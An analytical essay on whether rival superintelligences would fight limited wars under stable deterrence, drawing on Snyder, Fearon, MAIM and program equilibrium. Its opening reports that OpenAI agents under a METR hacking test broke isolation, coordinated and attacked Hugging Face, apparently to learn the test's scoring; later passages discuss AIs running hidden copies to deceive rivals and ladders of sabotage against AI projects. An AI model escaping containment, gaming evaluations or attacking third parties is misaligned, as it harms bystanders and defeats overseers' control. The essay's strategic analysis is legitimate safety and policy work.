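In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

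An AI system could malfunction and carry out a large, coordinated attack that nobody ordered. A rival that did order such an attack could therefore plausibly claim that its system had malfunctioned.

Genuine malfunctions give cover to deliberate attacks, just as A's aggression gave cover to B and C. Suppose one of A's systems malfunctions and damages B once a year. B can't tell these accidents from attacks, and it retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that an incident was deliberate. A can then launch three attacks a year without provoking B. If A's systems malfunctioned only once in ten years, A could launch only three attacks in ten years. A therefore has a reason to leave its systems slightly unreliable.

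Lindsay and Gartzke point out that a statement carries no information if an honest party and a liar would both make it. A's explanation becomes more believable if A backs it with something a saboteur would be unwilling to do, such as opening its records to B's inspectors, shutting down the system, or letting B choose the investigator. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR's investigation gave outsiders another account to compare with it. Superintelligences would find this harder, because records that prove A's innocence might also reveal how to attack A, and B might suspect that A had forged them.

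Another solution is to require A to compensate B for all damage that A's systems cause, so that B doesn't have to establish intent. An attack that gains A 2 and harms B by 5 then leaves A worse off by 3, whether or not A admits to it. This also gives A a reason to prevent accidents. The requirement fails if B can't trace the damage to A's systems, or if A gains more than B loses. Compensation is safer than retaliation here, because answering every accident with force would turn malfunctions into conflicts.

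Governments have begun to deal with part of this problem. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

Such a channel would be most useful in the first hours of an incident, when a government that has lost control of a system can warn the other before the damage appears. A warning before the attack is stronger evidence of an accident than an excuse afterwards, because a saboteur who gave a warning would lose surprise. In the Hugging Face case, however, OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack ended, so it could not have used a channel to give an early warning.

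### Harm to third parties

Stuxnet was designed to do damage only at Natanz, but it infected computers all over the world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so because it happened to have something they wanted, not because it was a rival. Attackers that want to hide their identity have a particular reason to involve outsiders, since an attack routed through a neutral country's computers is harder to trace.

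Outsiders may then suffer the retaliation too. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, it discovered intrusions into its military networks that came from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed the Iraqis. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

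The three-suspect example illustrates how such mistakes multiply. If each suspect has 100 opportunities, D punishes the wrong one 12 times while all three behave alike, and 28 times after A becomes aggressive and the others adjust. The example still understates the risk to bystanders, because D knows how often each suspect attacks and so would never punish a party that never attacks. A real defender has to guess, as the United States did wrongly in 1998.

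Limited conflict through proxies can also do more total harm while harming the rivals less. Suppose two rivals would each lose 2 by fighting over a data centre on their shared border. If they let proxies fight in a third country, each rival loses 0.5 and the third country loses 20. Both rivals prefer the proxy war, though it raises the total loss from 4 to 21. A rivalry may therefore look safer to the two sides that deter each other while becoming much more dangerous for everyone else. If the rivals were superintelligences that did not care about people, human societies could be among the third parties harmed.

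Trusilo and Danks argue that developers bear some moral responsibility for any reasonably foreseeable use of their systems, including use by proxy forces and in conflicts short of war. Developers can reduce that responsibility by taking steps to make such uses less likely. The same standard would hold a sponsor responsible for what its proxy foreseeably does, even without proof that the sponsor specifically ordered it. But someone would have to enforce the standard, and a third party weak enough to serve as a battlefield could rarely do so against either rival. The third party would have more influence if both rivals needed something it could withhold, such as energy, minerals or access to its networks.

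## Whether deterrence between superintelligences could be that stable

Premise 1 of the argument for applying the paradox to superintelligences is that each rival reliably deters the other from all-out war. Deterrence is near-perfectly stable only if neither side can disarm the other, both know this, and accidental all-out war is almost impossible. No nuclear rivalry has fully met these conditions. Two superintelligences might come closer because they could copy themselves, study each other more thoroughly and make fewer mistakes. But they might also invent ways to disarm each other faster than either could adapt.

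Most published work is about whether one state with very advanced AI could overcome another state's nuclear weapons. A 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues, reported in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), is closer to the subject here. They thought rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

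### Copies, hidden weapons and shared flaws

A superintelligence is software, so it could keep copies of itself in many places, and any surviving copy could order retaliation. Suppose B keeps 20 copies, each with its own weapons, and a surprise attack by A has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, A destroys all 20 about 36 per cent of the time. If B keeps 100 copies, A destroys them all about 0.6 per cent of the time.

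The chances would probably not be independent, because identical copies have identical flaws. If there is a 5 per cent chance that A has found a trick that works against every copy, A has at least a 5 per cent chance of disarming B, however many copies B makes. B would be safer with several kinds of system that work in different ways. The United States similarly divides its nuclear weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines.

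Copies may also be hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot any data centre large enough to build a superintelligence. But B doesn't need a superintelligence at every site. A simple machine that can launch a missile may be enough, and may give a clever enemy less to exploit than a complicated one.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, make a similar point about states. They imagine that one country has artificial general intelligence (AGI), highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and that its nuclear-armed rivals do not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are not so sure. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers,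 and missiles can still work with 1950s technology. American weapons aren't connected to any outside network, so nobody can hack them directly. Submarines are hard to find because churning seawater limits how well engine noise carries.

Goldstein and Salib concede that an attacker might hack the systems that transmit launch orders. They think the most common mistake people make about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to assume that nothing would be difficult for it. Their argument applies to a defender without AGI. If both sides were superintelligences, the defender could invent better hiding places while the attacker invented better sensors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AGI might make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects. Nobody knows whether methods of hiding weapons or methods of finding them would improve faster.

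How secure the forces need to be depends on what an attacker could win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for nuclear states. A first strike is worthwhile if the prize for success is greater than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of the strike itself. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1.

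| Chance that the strike disarms the enemy | Prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 10% | 910 |

If a border province was worth less than 12, it would not justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success. But a superintelligence that destroyed its only rival might gain everything the two would otherwise contest for centuries. If A valued that at 1,000, it would strike even with a 10 per cent chance of success. Forces that would deter a government might therefore not deter a superintelligence with very large ambitions.

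*Strategic Preemption* contrasts this nuclear case with a race to build AGI, in which it finds no credible second strike. That conclusion follows from its assumption that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain, an assumption that Goldstein and Salib question.

### Safer forces and more accidents

States that thought AGI might neutralise their arsenals would try to protect them. Goldstein and Salib describe some of the ways they might do this:

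- An American president, who alone can now order a launch, could share that authority with others in case drones assassinated the president.
- A state could build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly sends it a coded signal to wait.
- A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. This threat would work even against perfect missile defences.

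These measures would make retaliation more certain, but Goldstein and Salib warn that they would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. A superintelligence that protected itself this way would be harder to disarm, but an accidental all-out war would no longer be almost impossible.

Security can also reduce accidents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects that if today's nuclear states add AI to their forces, those confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer dangerous risks with it, such as allowing escalation at machine speed. He acknowledges that there is too little evidence yet to test this. His reasoning fits Schelling's point that a government with secure forces can wait out a false alarm.

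Two superintelligences that were secure against being disarmed could wait days before retaliating and compare evidence from many sources, while two that were not might feel forced to react within seconds. If so, the requirements that neither side can disarm the other and that accidents almost never happen would tend to be met or missed together, except where security comes from automatic launch.

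A superintelligence would probably make fewer errors than a human officer, but it would have little experience to learn from. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train an early-warning algorithm on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, used his own judgement to decide that it had malfunctioned. If a superintelligence used the same flawed model of its rival to detect attacks and to check the alarms, the check would do little to catch false ones.

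### Proving that a hidden force exists

Retaliatory forces deter only if the rival knows about them, but B can't reveal where they are without making them vulnerable. A superintelligence might solve this problem with cryptography. Suppose B claims to have 100 armed sites. It gives A an encrypted list of their locations that B can't change later. A picks ten entries at random, and B decrypts those entries so that A can inspect the sites. If only 50 of the 100 sites were real, the chance that all ten passed would be less than one in a thousand. After the inspection, B would have to move or replace the ten sites it had revealed.

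Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use AI inspectors, which would examine a data centre and report only whether it complied with an agreement. Human inspectors might learn or leak other secrets.

It is harder to prove that a weapon does not exist than that it does. B can show that its sites are real, but it can't be sure that A has no secret method of finding them all. This worry gives B little reason to attack as long as A's forces are secure, because A would retaliate. But it might lead B to adopt a dead hand or sabotage A's research.

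### How long the balance would last

Even if two superintelligences achieved a stable balance, new discoveries could upset it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises this concern about states. A small lead in AI could help its owner develop better AI and other technologies faster, until rivals found it practically impossible to catch up. As a remedy, the paper discusses guarantees that no major state's AI programme will significantly change the balance of power.

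A given delay is more dangerous when progress is faster. Suppose B is three months behind A. If capability doubles every year, A is about 19 per cent more capable than B. If it doubles every month, A is eight times as capable.

Risk may also depend more on the number of discoveries than on the number of years. If each major discovery has a 0.1 per cent chance of letting one side disarm the other, the chance that at least one of 1,000 discoveries does so is about 63 per cent. Superintelligences might make that many in far less time than human scientists, who might need centuries. The danger would shrink if new discoveries helped the defender as much as the attacker, or if the important ones eventually ran out.

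*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. Supporters of the race assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an advantage would require a leap in capability too sudden for other states to match or prevent, and the ability to undermine nuclear retaliation. They argue that if deterrence is still possible after someone has built superintelligence, then superintelligence does not give such an advantage.

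So if deterrence survives, winning the race is worth less than its supporters claim, and if it doesn't, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it is complete. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might limit its attack to cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that the war would not escalate.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion about deterrence is nearly true by definition, since an advantage is hardly decisive if the loser can still destroy the winner. Whether deterrence would survive remains open, and they do not claim to know. They assume a decisive advantage only to show that racing would then be dangerous.

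A state could also gain a great deal without a decisive advantage. Goldstein and Salib expect that if nuclear deterrence holds, a state with AGI might pick proxy fights "with impunity" but not invade nuclear-armed states. This resembles Snyder's paradox, but it would happen because one side had become much stronger in conventional war, whether or not retaliation had become more secure. Two evenly matched superintelligences would not have that reason to fight.

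Whether states race at all may depend on how decisive they expect victory to be. Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. Holding back together is worth 3 to each side and racing together is worth 2, but racing alone is worth 4 and leaves the other side with 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI would completely dominate the others. If they are right, racing alone is worth less than its supporters assume.

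Premise 1 is most plausible if two superintelligences develop slowly and at a similar pace, so that each can build varied, hidden forces before the other learns to find them. If one pulls far ahead within weeks, its rival may never acquire the means to deter it.

### Deterring a breakthrough with sabotage

Some strategists want states to prevent any rival from pulling ahead in this way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, relies on four claims:

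1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one would endanger them all.
2. Rivals will accept neither outcome, so they will act before the project succeeds.
3. AI projects are easy to spy on and damage.
4. A state that expects rivals to wreck its project has little reason to make a bid for dominance.

They arrange the possible attacks on a ladder.

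| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and spying on their facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training runs or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres or power plants, or deleting code |
| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres or threatening assets unrelated to AI |

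Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger war. They also want states to put large data centres far from cities and to agree not to fortify them. They model this agreement on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their defences and so remained vulnerable to each other. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it.

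In Snyder's paradox, limited conflict is a by-product of deterrence, whereas under MAIM states use limited sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance. Baum and colleagues suggested the opposite, using the threat of retaliation to protect AI infrastructure from attack.

MAIM is an arrangement between states, meant to stop any of them from gaining sole control of a superintelligence, but existing superintelligences could use the same method. If B thought A's research would soon produce a way to disarm B, it might sabotage A's laboratories to preserve the balance. This would look like the kind of raid that Snyder's paradox predicts, but B would be acting because it feared that deterrence would fail, whereas Snyder's states fight because they trust it to hold.

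### Can rivals see enough?

MAIM is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to sabotage it, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could see enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are much harder to observe. For example, senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent considerably less than American companies spent on their best models.

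Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to respond, that many laboratories share the work, and that a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal it. A state might therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival is close to a breakthrough in one month out of 100, and spies raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time when it is close and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. Only about 15 per cent of the alarms are correct. A state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, but if it waited for proof it might act too late. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to, much like the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling analysed.

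Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They think inspections and clear warnings would make it less dangerous. They also expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, giving rivals time to act. Other critics had objected that a state might not know who had sabotaged its project, or might be unable to retaliate reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation, because it works by disabling a threatening project preemptively.

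They are right that rejecting MAIM would not make rival projects any easier to see. But if governments plan to sabotage projects that alarm them, a false alarm is more likely to lead to an attack. After an attack, the victim may also blame the wrong state and retaliate against it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often turn out unpredictably, which can hide sabotage. The same unpredictability could make an innocent failure look like sabotage.

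Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is that a state loses its project whether it stops or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that fortifying the project would reveal its intentions. Their reply shows how MAIM could delay such a state, but not that it would deter it.

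### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr doubts that the threat behind MAIM is credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also finds it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But it adds that they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very rapidly.

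Mazarr and two colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and would support the promise with transparency.
- Each would improve its intelligence about the other's progress.
- Each would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind.
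- Each would disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could escape retaliation, whereas MAIM relies instead on threats to strike first. He wants states to preserve many ways of retaliating, so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War and similarly propose deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

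States could not fully follow both proposals, because MAIM needs data centres to remain vulnerable and Mazarr wants to protect them. Which proposal is wiser depends largely on how quickly superintelligence develops. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. If he is right, states have time to repair weaknesses as they appear. But if one state could gain a large lead within weeks, defences built against existing weapons might soon be useless against new ones.

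For two superintelligences that already exist, Mazarr's approach is the better guide, because it relies on each being able to survive an attack and retaliate. Under MAIM, each would have to notice every dangerous project in time.

### When a limited defeat makes a first strike attractive

Snyder also thought that limited conflict could lead to all-out war, so even secure deterrence might not survive one. According to Johnson, Snyder wrote that events such as suffering a limited nuclear strike or being in danger of losing a limited conventional war "may drastically increase the potential cost and risk of not striking first".

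This link doesn't require an accident, because the losing side may reason like Wohlstetter's desperate government. The earlier payoffs can be used to work out how bad the defeat would have to be. Suppose A is losing a local war and will lose a certain amount from the defeat unless all-out war breaks out first. With vulnerable forces, A loses 10 if it alone strikes and 60 if both sides strike. With secure forces, those losses are 95 and 97. If A waits and B strikes, A loses 100 in either case.

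| A's loss from a local defeat | Vulnerable forces: A strikes if B's chance of striking is above | Secure forces: A strikes if B's chance of striking is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 97% |
| 5 | 11% | 97% |
| 50 | A always strikes | 94% |
| 90 | A always strikes | 63% |

Secure forces nearly remove the danger unless the local defeat is almost as bad as all-out war. Premise 3 excludes attacks that threaten the victim's means of retaliation, but ordinary fighting can damage them unintentionally. If B destroyed power stations that A's hidden forces relied on, those forces might become vulnerable while A was already losing the war. A would then have an urgent reason to strike before it lost the ability.

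Johnson's two fictional Taiwan scenarios illustrate other ways in which a limited conflict could upset the balance. Both are set in 2030.

The earlier scenario begins at 6.30 a.m., when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel and sinks it. Disinformation and cyberattacks follow. An American AI system that is still being tested recommends a show of force, and the White House sends an unmanned bomber over the Taiwan Strait. A Chinese AI system interprets this as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders, who fear that the United States is about to disarm them, agree. By 7.55 the American system has recommended a limited nuclear response. Millions of people die before the two governments stop fighting.

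In the other scenario, China invades Taiwan. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their commanders attack an American aircraft carrier without human approval. The United States bombs a Chinese naval base that houses nuclear submarines. China sees this as an attempt to destroy its sea-based deterrent, so it attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii.

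Johnson acknowledges that commanders in the first story might have gained time to think and avoided the war. In that story, he assumes the United States has accepted mutual vulnerability with China, so the crisis depends on Chinese leaders mistakenly believing that a disarming attack is coming. In the second story, drones act without orders and an American attack threatens part of China's retaliatory force. Near-perfect stability would rule out most of these failures.

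Johnson doubts that better technology could make deterrence that stable. He cites Jervis's argument about better brakes to suggest that states with safer systems would take more risks. Two superintelligences might avoid this by agreeing to use their safer systems to slow down in a crisis, but each would be tempted to press the other harder once it knew a mistake was unlikely to destroy them both.

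A near-zero risk of accidental all-out war would also leave much of Johnson's concern unaddressed, because one of his stories ends with a limited nuclear exchange and the other with a single nuclear detonation. The paradox covers limited nuclear use, so two superintelligences could avoid all-out war throughout their rivalry and still fight limited wars that killed millions of people.

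## Whether superintelligences would settle instead of fight

The most serious difficulty in applying the paradox to superintelligences is that limited conflict wastes energy, machines and computing capacity that both rivals could put to better use. If they are clever enough to avoid an all-out war because it would ruin them, they should also be able to avoid a series of raids that leaves both worse off. The argument for extending the paradox rules this out by assuming that the rivals still want incompatible things (premise 2) and that no settlement serves both sides better than continued conflict (premise 5).

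### The range of possible deals

The standard argument against premise 5 comes from work on states that doesn't consider AI. Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that both sides lose something by fighting, so some division of the prize should suit both better than war.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer damage worth 10 in the war. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, and any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both. If A had a 70 per cent chance of winning, the range would move to between 60 and 80. A would get a better deal because it was stronger, but neither side would have a reason to fight. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and war would make A lose the equivalent of a share *a* of the prize and B a share *b*, both prefer any deal that gives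 A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Fearon gave three reasons why rational rivals might still fail to make such a deal. Each may have private information about its strength or resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. One may later gain by breaking the deal, which is a commitment problem. Or the prize may be impossible to divide.

The same reasoning applies to small conflicts. If each side loses 1 instead of 10 by fighting, both still prefer any split that gives A between 49 and 51. Taken literally, premise 5 is false for rivals that dislike losses and can divide what they want. It is plausible only if it means that they can't find a better settlement or can't trust each other to keep it.

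More secure deterrence narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose a local fight costs each side 1 and has a 5 per cent chance of becoming an all-out war, which is worth −100 to each. Fighting is then worth about 42, so the range runs from 42 to 58. If the chance of all-out war falls to zero, the range shrinks to between 49 and 51. Fearon thought private information might be harder to overcome when the range is small. This supports a weaker form of premise 4. Safer fighting gives well-informed rivals no reason to fight, but it makes them more likely to miss a deal when they have private information.

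Risk aversion widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose the prize is 100 units and each side gets nine-tenths of its value from the first 50. Each would then prefer a certain 28 units to an even chance of 100 or nothing, even if fighting did no damage. The effect is strongest when the prize is a large part of what the rivals own. It is weaker in most limited conflicts, which are over small parts, because the last unit is then worth about as much as the first.

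Premise 2 is easier to defend. Two superintelligences with quite different goals would probably still compete for energy and computing capacity, because both would find them useful. But they might be able to end the rivalry. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a "value handshake", in which two AGIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty between them. If both gave this successor everything they had, premise 2 would no longer hold. The essay is one of the few works on AI systems dealing directly with each other, and is part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022).

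### Strength that a rival can't prove

Suppose A has an even chance of winning but doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 or 30. B would concede up to 60 in the first case and up to 80 in the second. If A demands 60, B accepts either way. If A demands 80, B accepts only if war would cost it 30, and otherwise they fight, which is worth 40 to A. A therefore does better on average by demanding 80 if it thinks the higher cost is more likely. A may then cause a war even though it knows that some deal would leave both better off.

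B can't prevent this by saying that it would lose only 10 in a war, because it would say the same if the true figure were 30. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind, letting B speak first changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

His main historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. The tsar and his advisers thought Japan would not dare to attack, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan could not simply announce how strong it was, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining its plan to win would have made winning harder.

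AGIs might solve this problem by letting copies of themselves inspect each other. According to Clifton, the copies could report back only the information that the two sides need to reach a bargain. Sometimes the ability to prove one's strength is enough. Suppose strength runs from 1 to 10 and each rival can prove its own. A rival of strength 10 will do so. Anyone who stays silent must then be a 9 at most, so a 9 does better to prove it too. The same reasoning applies down the scale, so every rival except the weakest gains by proving its strength.

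This reasoning fails if a rival can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness, as was the case for Japan. Clifton proposes conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its secrets only after A has committed not to exploit them. The two then hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a war would have.

Such inspections may not always be possible. An AGI's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that a rival would have to run simulations that need a lot of computing power to discover it, and even then the rival might doubt that it had the right data. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which is about conflict between people and AI with broadly human abilities, is more pessimistic. It argues that information failures are especially likely in that case, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two superintelligences built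 on different principles might find each other just as hard to understand.

Rivals that can't inspect each other may fight to find out who is stronger. Fearon notes that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is more powerful than others realise. Near-perfect deterrence would make such tests safer, so superintelligences might fight small battles to compare their strength. Once both sides knew the result, they would have no reason to test again until an important invention might have changed it, so this motive would lead to occasional bursts of fighting rather than constant conflict.

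### Deals that one side would later break

Two rivals can fail to settle even if they know everything about each other. Suppose A is growing stronger and B isn't. A can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but once it is stronger, it will have a strong incentive to break that promise.

Fearon models this with a prize that yields 1 a year. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ in every later year. From next year on, A will demand the most that B would concede without a fight. Even if A lets B have everything this year, B does better to attack at once if

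δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is what war costs B and δ is the weight that both give to next year compared with this one. With δ at 0.9, *c* at 2 and even odds this year, B attacks if A's chance of winning is going to rise above about 58 per cent. B doesn't have to expect an attack by A. It attacks because it fears the peace terms that it would have to accept later.

But if the war is ruinous, with *c* at 100, B doesn't attack however fast A grows, because the right-hand side is 1 and the left-hand side stays below 1 when δ is 0.9. Secure retaliation could therefore prevent an all-out preventive war but leave B a reason to fight a limited one, if a limited victory would secure B's share.

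An advantage to attacking first can also prevent a settlement. Suppose whoever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning the prize of 100, and each side still loses 10 by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 55 to either rival. No division of 100 can give both of them at least 55, so at least one will always be tempted to attack. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Second-strike forces remove the temptation to start an all-out war, but not the temptation to strike first in cyberspace, where a secret method of attack may work only once.

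A could try to reassure B by giving up some of its new strength. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A superintelligence could similarly share a discovery or hand over computing capacity.

Laboratory experiments with people support the basic theory. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), participants bargained in two stages, and one side became more likely to win a fight in the second. Participants fought fewer preventive wars when this shift was smaller or when the rising side could commit itself. Heavy losses from fighting almost eliminated these wars, as long as the rising side made a large enough first offer. If near-perfect deterrence kept the losses from limited conflict between superintelligences small, those losses would not prevent it in the same way.

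### Why reassurance is difficult

States already face a version of this problem with AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties. A penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial to a state that AI has made far stronger, and a government that is sincere now may want different things later.

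Spending money to look peaceful doesn't help much. Suppose a peaceful state gains 50 by avoiding a preventive war, while an aggressive one gains 500 because it plans to dominate everyone afterwards. The aggressive state would be willing to pay more for the same reassuring gesture, so other states can't use the gesture to tell which kind of state they face.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that a state can recover by keeping its promise. The aggressive state might place 600 in escrow and lose it if it attacked, which would make attacking unprofitable. But the deposit must be worth more than domination, and its holder must remain able to withhold it. Two superintelligences may have no such third party. Graded replies like those proposed against salami tactics could enforce small promises, but not a promise whose breach would leave the victim too weak to reply.

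The problem is less severe when the rival is uncertain. Patell and Guest point out that other states may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or may expect the advantage to be temporary. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. Superintelligences with accurate forecasts would have less of this helpful doubt.

### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike a government, a computer program can, at least in principle, show a rival the mechanism it will use to make decisions. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea in a 2004 paper on what he called program equilibrium. In his setup, each player submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing.

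Suppose A and B each decide whether to raid the other's data centres. A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps out | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps out** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A raids** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Raiding is better for each side whatever the other does, so both raid and get 1, although both would get 3 if they kept out. Suppose each side instead submits this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, keep out. Otherwise, raid." Both then keep out. If A switches to a program that always raids, B's program detects the difference and raids too, so A gets 1 instead of 3. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so they don't need a court or a police force.

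Requiring identical code is fragile, because two programs designed to do the same thing may differ by a comma. A program called FairBot avoids this problem by not raiding if it can prove that the other program won't raid. Two FairBots cooperate even if different engineers wrote them, and a program that always raids gains nothing against a FairBot.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI might also alter its own goals to improve its ability to cooperate, promise and threaten. This would work only if others could at least partly observe those goals. If A made itself value keeping a treaty, it would no longer gain by breaking it. But the same technique would make its threats more believable.

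Program equilibrium is the best reason to expect superintelligences to settle where governments would fight. It requires the program A shows B to be the one that controls A's weapons, which is a strong condition. A could show B a peaceful program and run a different one, or run the peaceful program while a hidden copy of itself prepared a raid elsewhere.

Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty for states that want to verify each other's AI. An inspector would have to confirm that the known systems are safe and that there are no unknown ones. A system that can't itself be used for an attack might still help build a successor that can, or invent a weapon that works without AI. Each system could refuse to build a successor unless the successor had the same restriction, but Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult. They also expect it to be risky, because it could make bad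 goals permanent.

### Guarantees in hardware

Rivals might find it easier to trust chips than code. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses AI chips with an attached processor that could prove what the chip had done and restrict its use. In its proposals, which are for states, two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors gave different outputs. Alternatively, each bloc could build the sealed enclosures around the other's chips, which would give it good reason to make them hard to open.

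Inspectors would also test a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000 and a cheat had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Breaking a limit on AI development would require many compromised chips, so sampling works fairly well against it. But a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model out of the system, and the inspectors would have a one in 1,000 chance of catching it. Inspectors would also have to look for secret stockpiles of ordinary chips.

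Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. For superintelligences, the greater doubt is whether either would trust the result. Governments could rely on open designs that many experts had checked, but a superintelligence would have to believe that it had not missed a flaw its rival had found.

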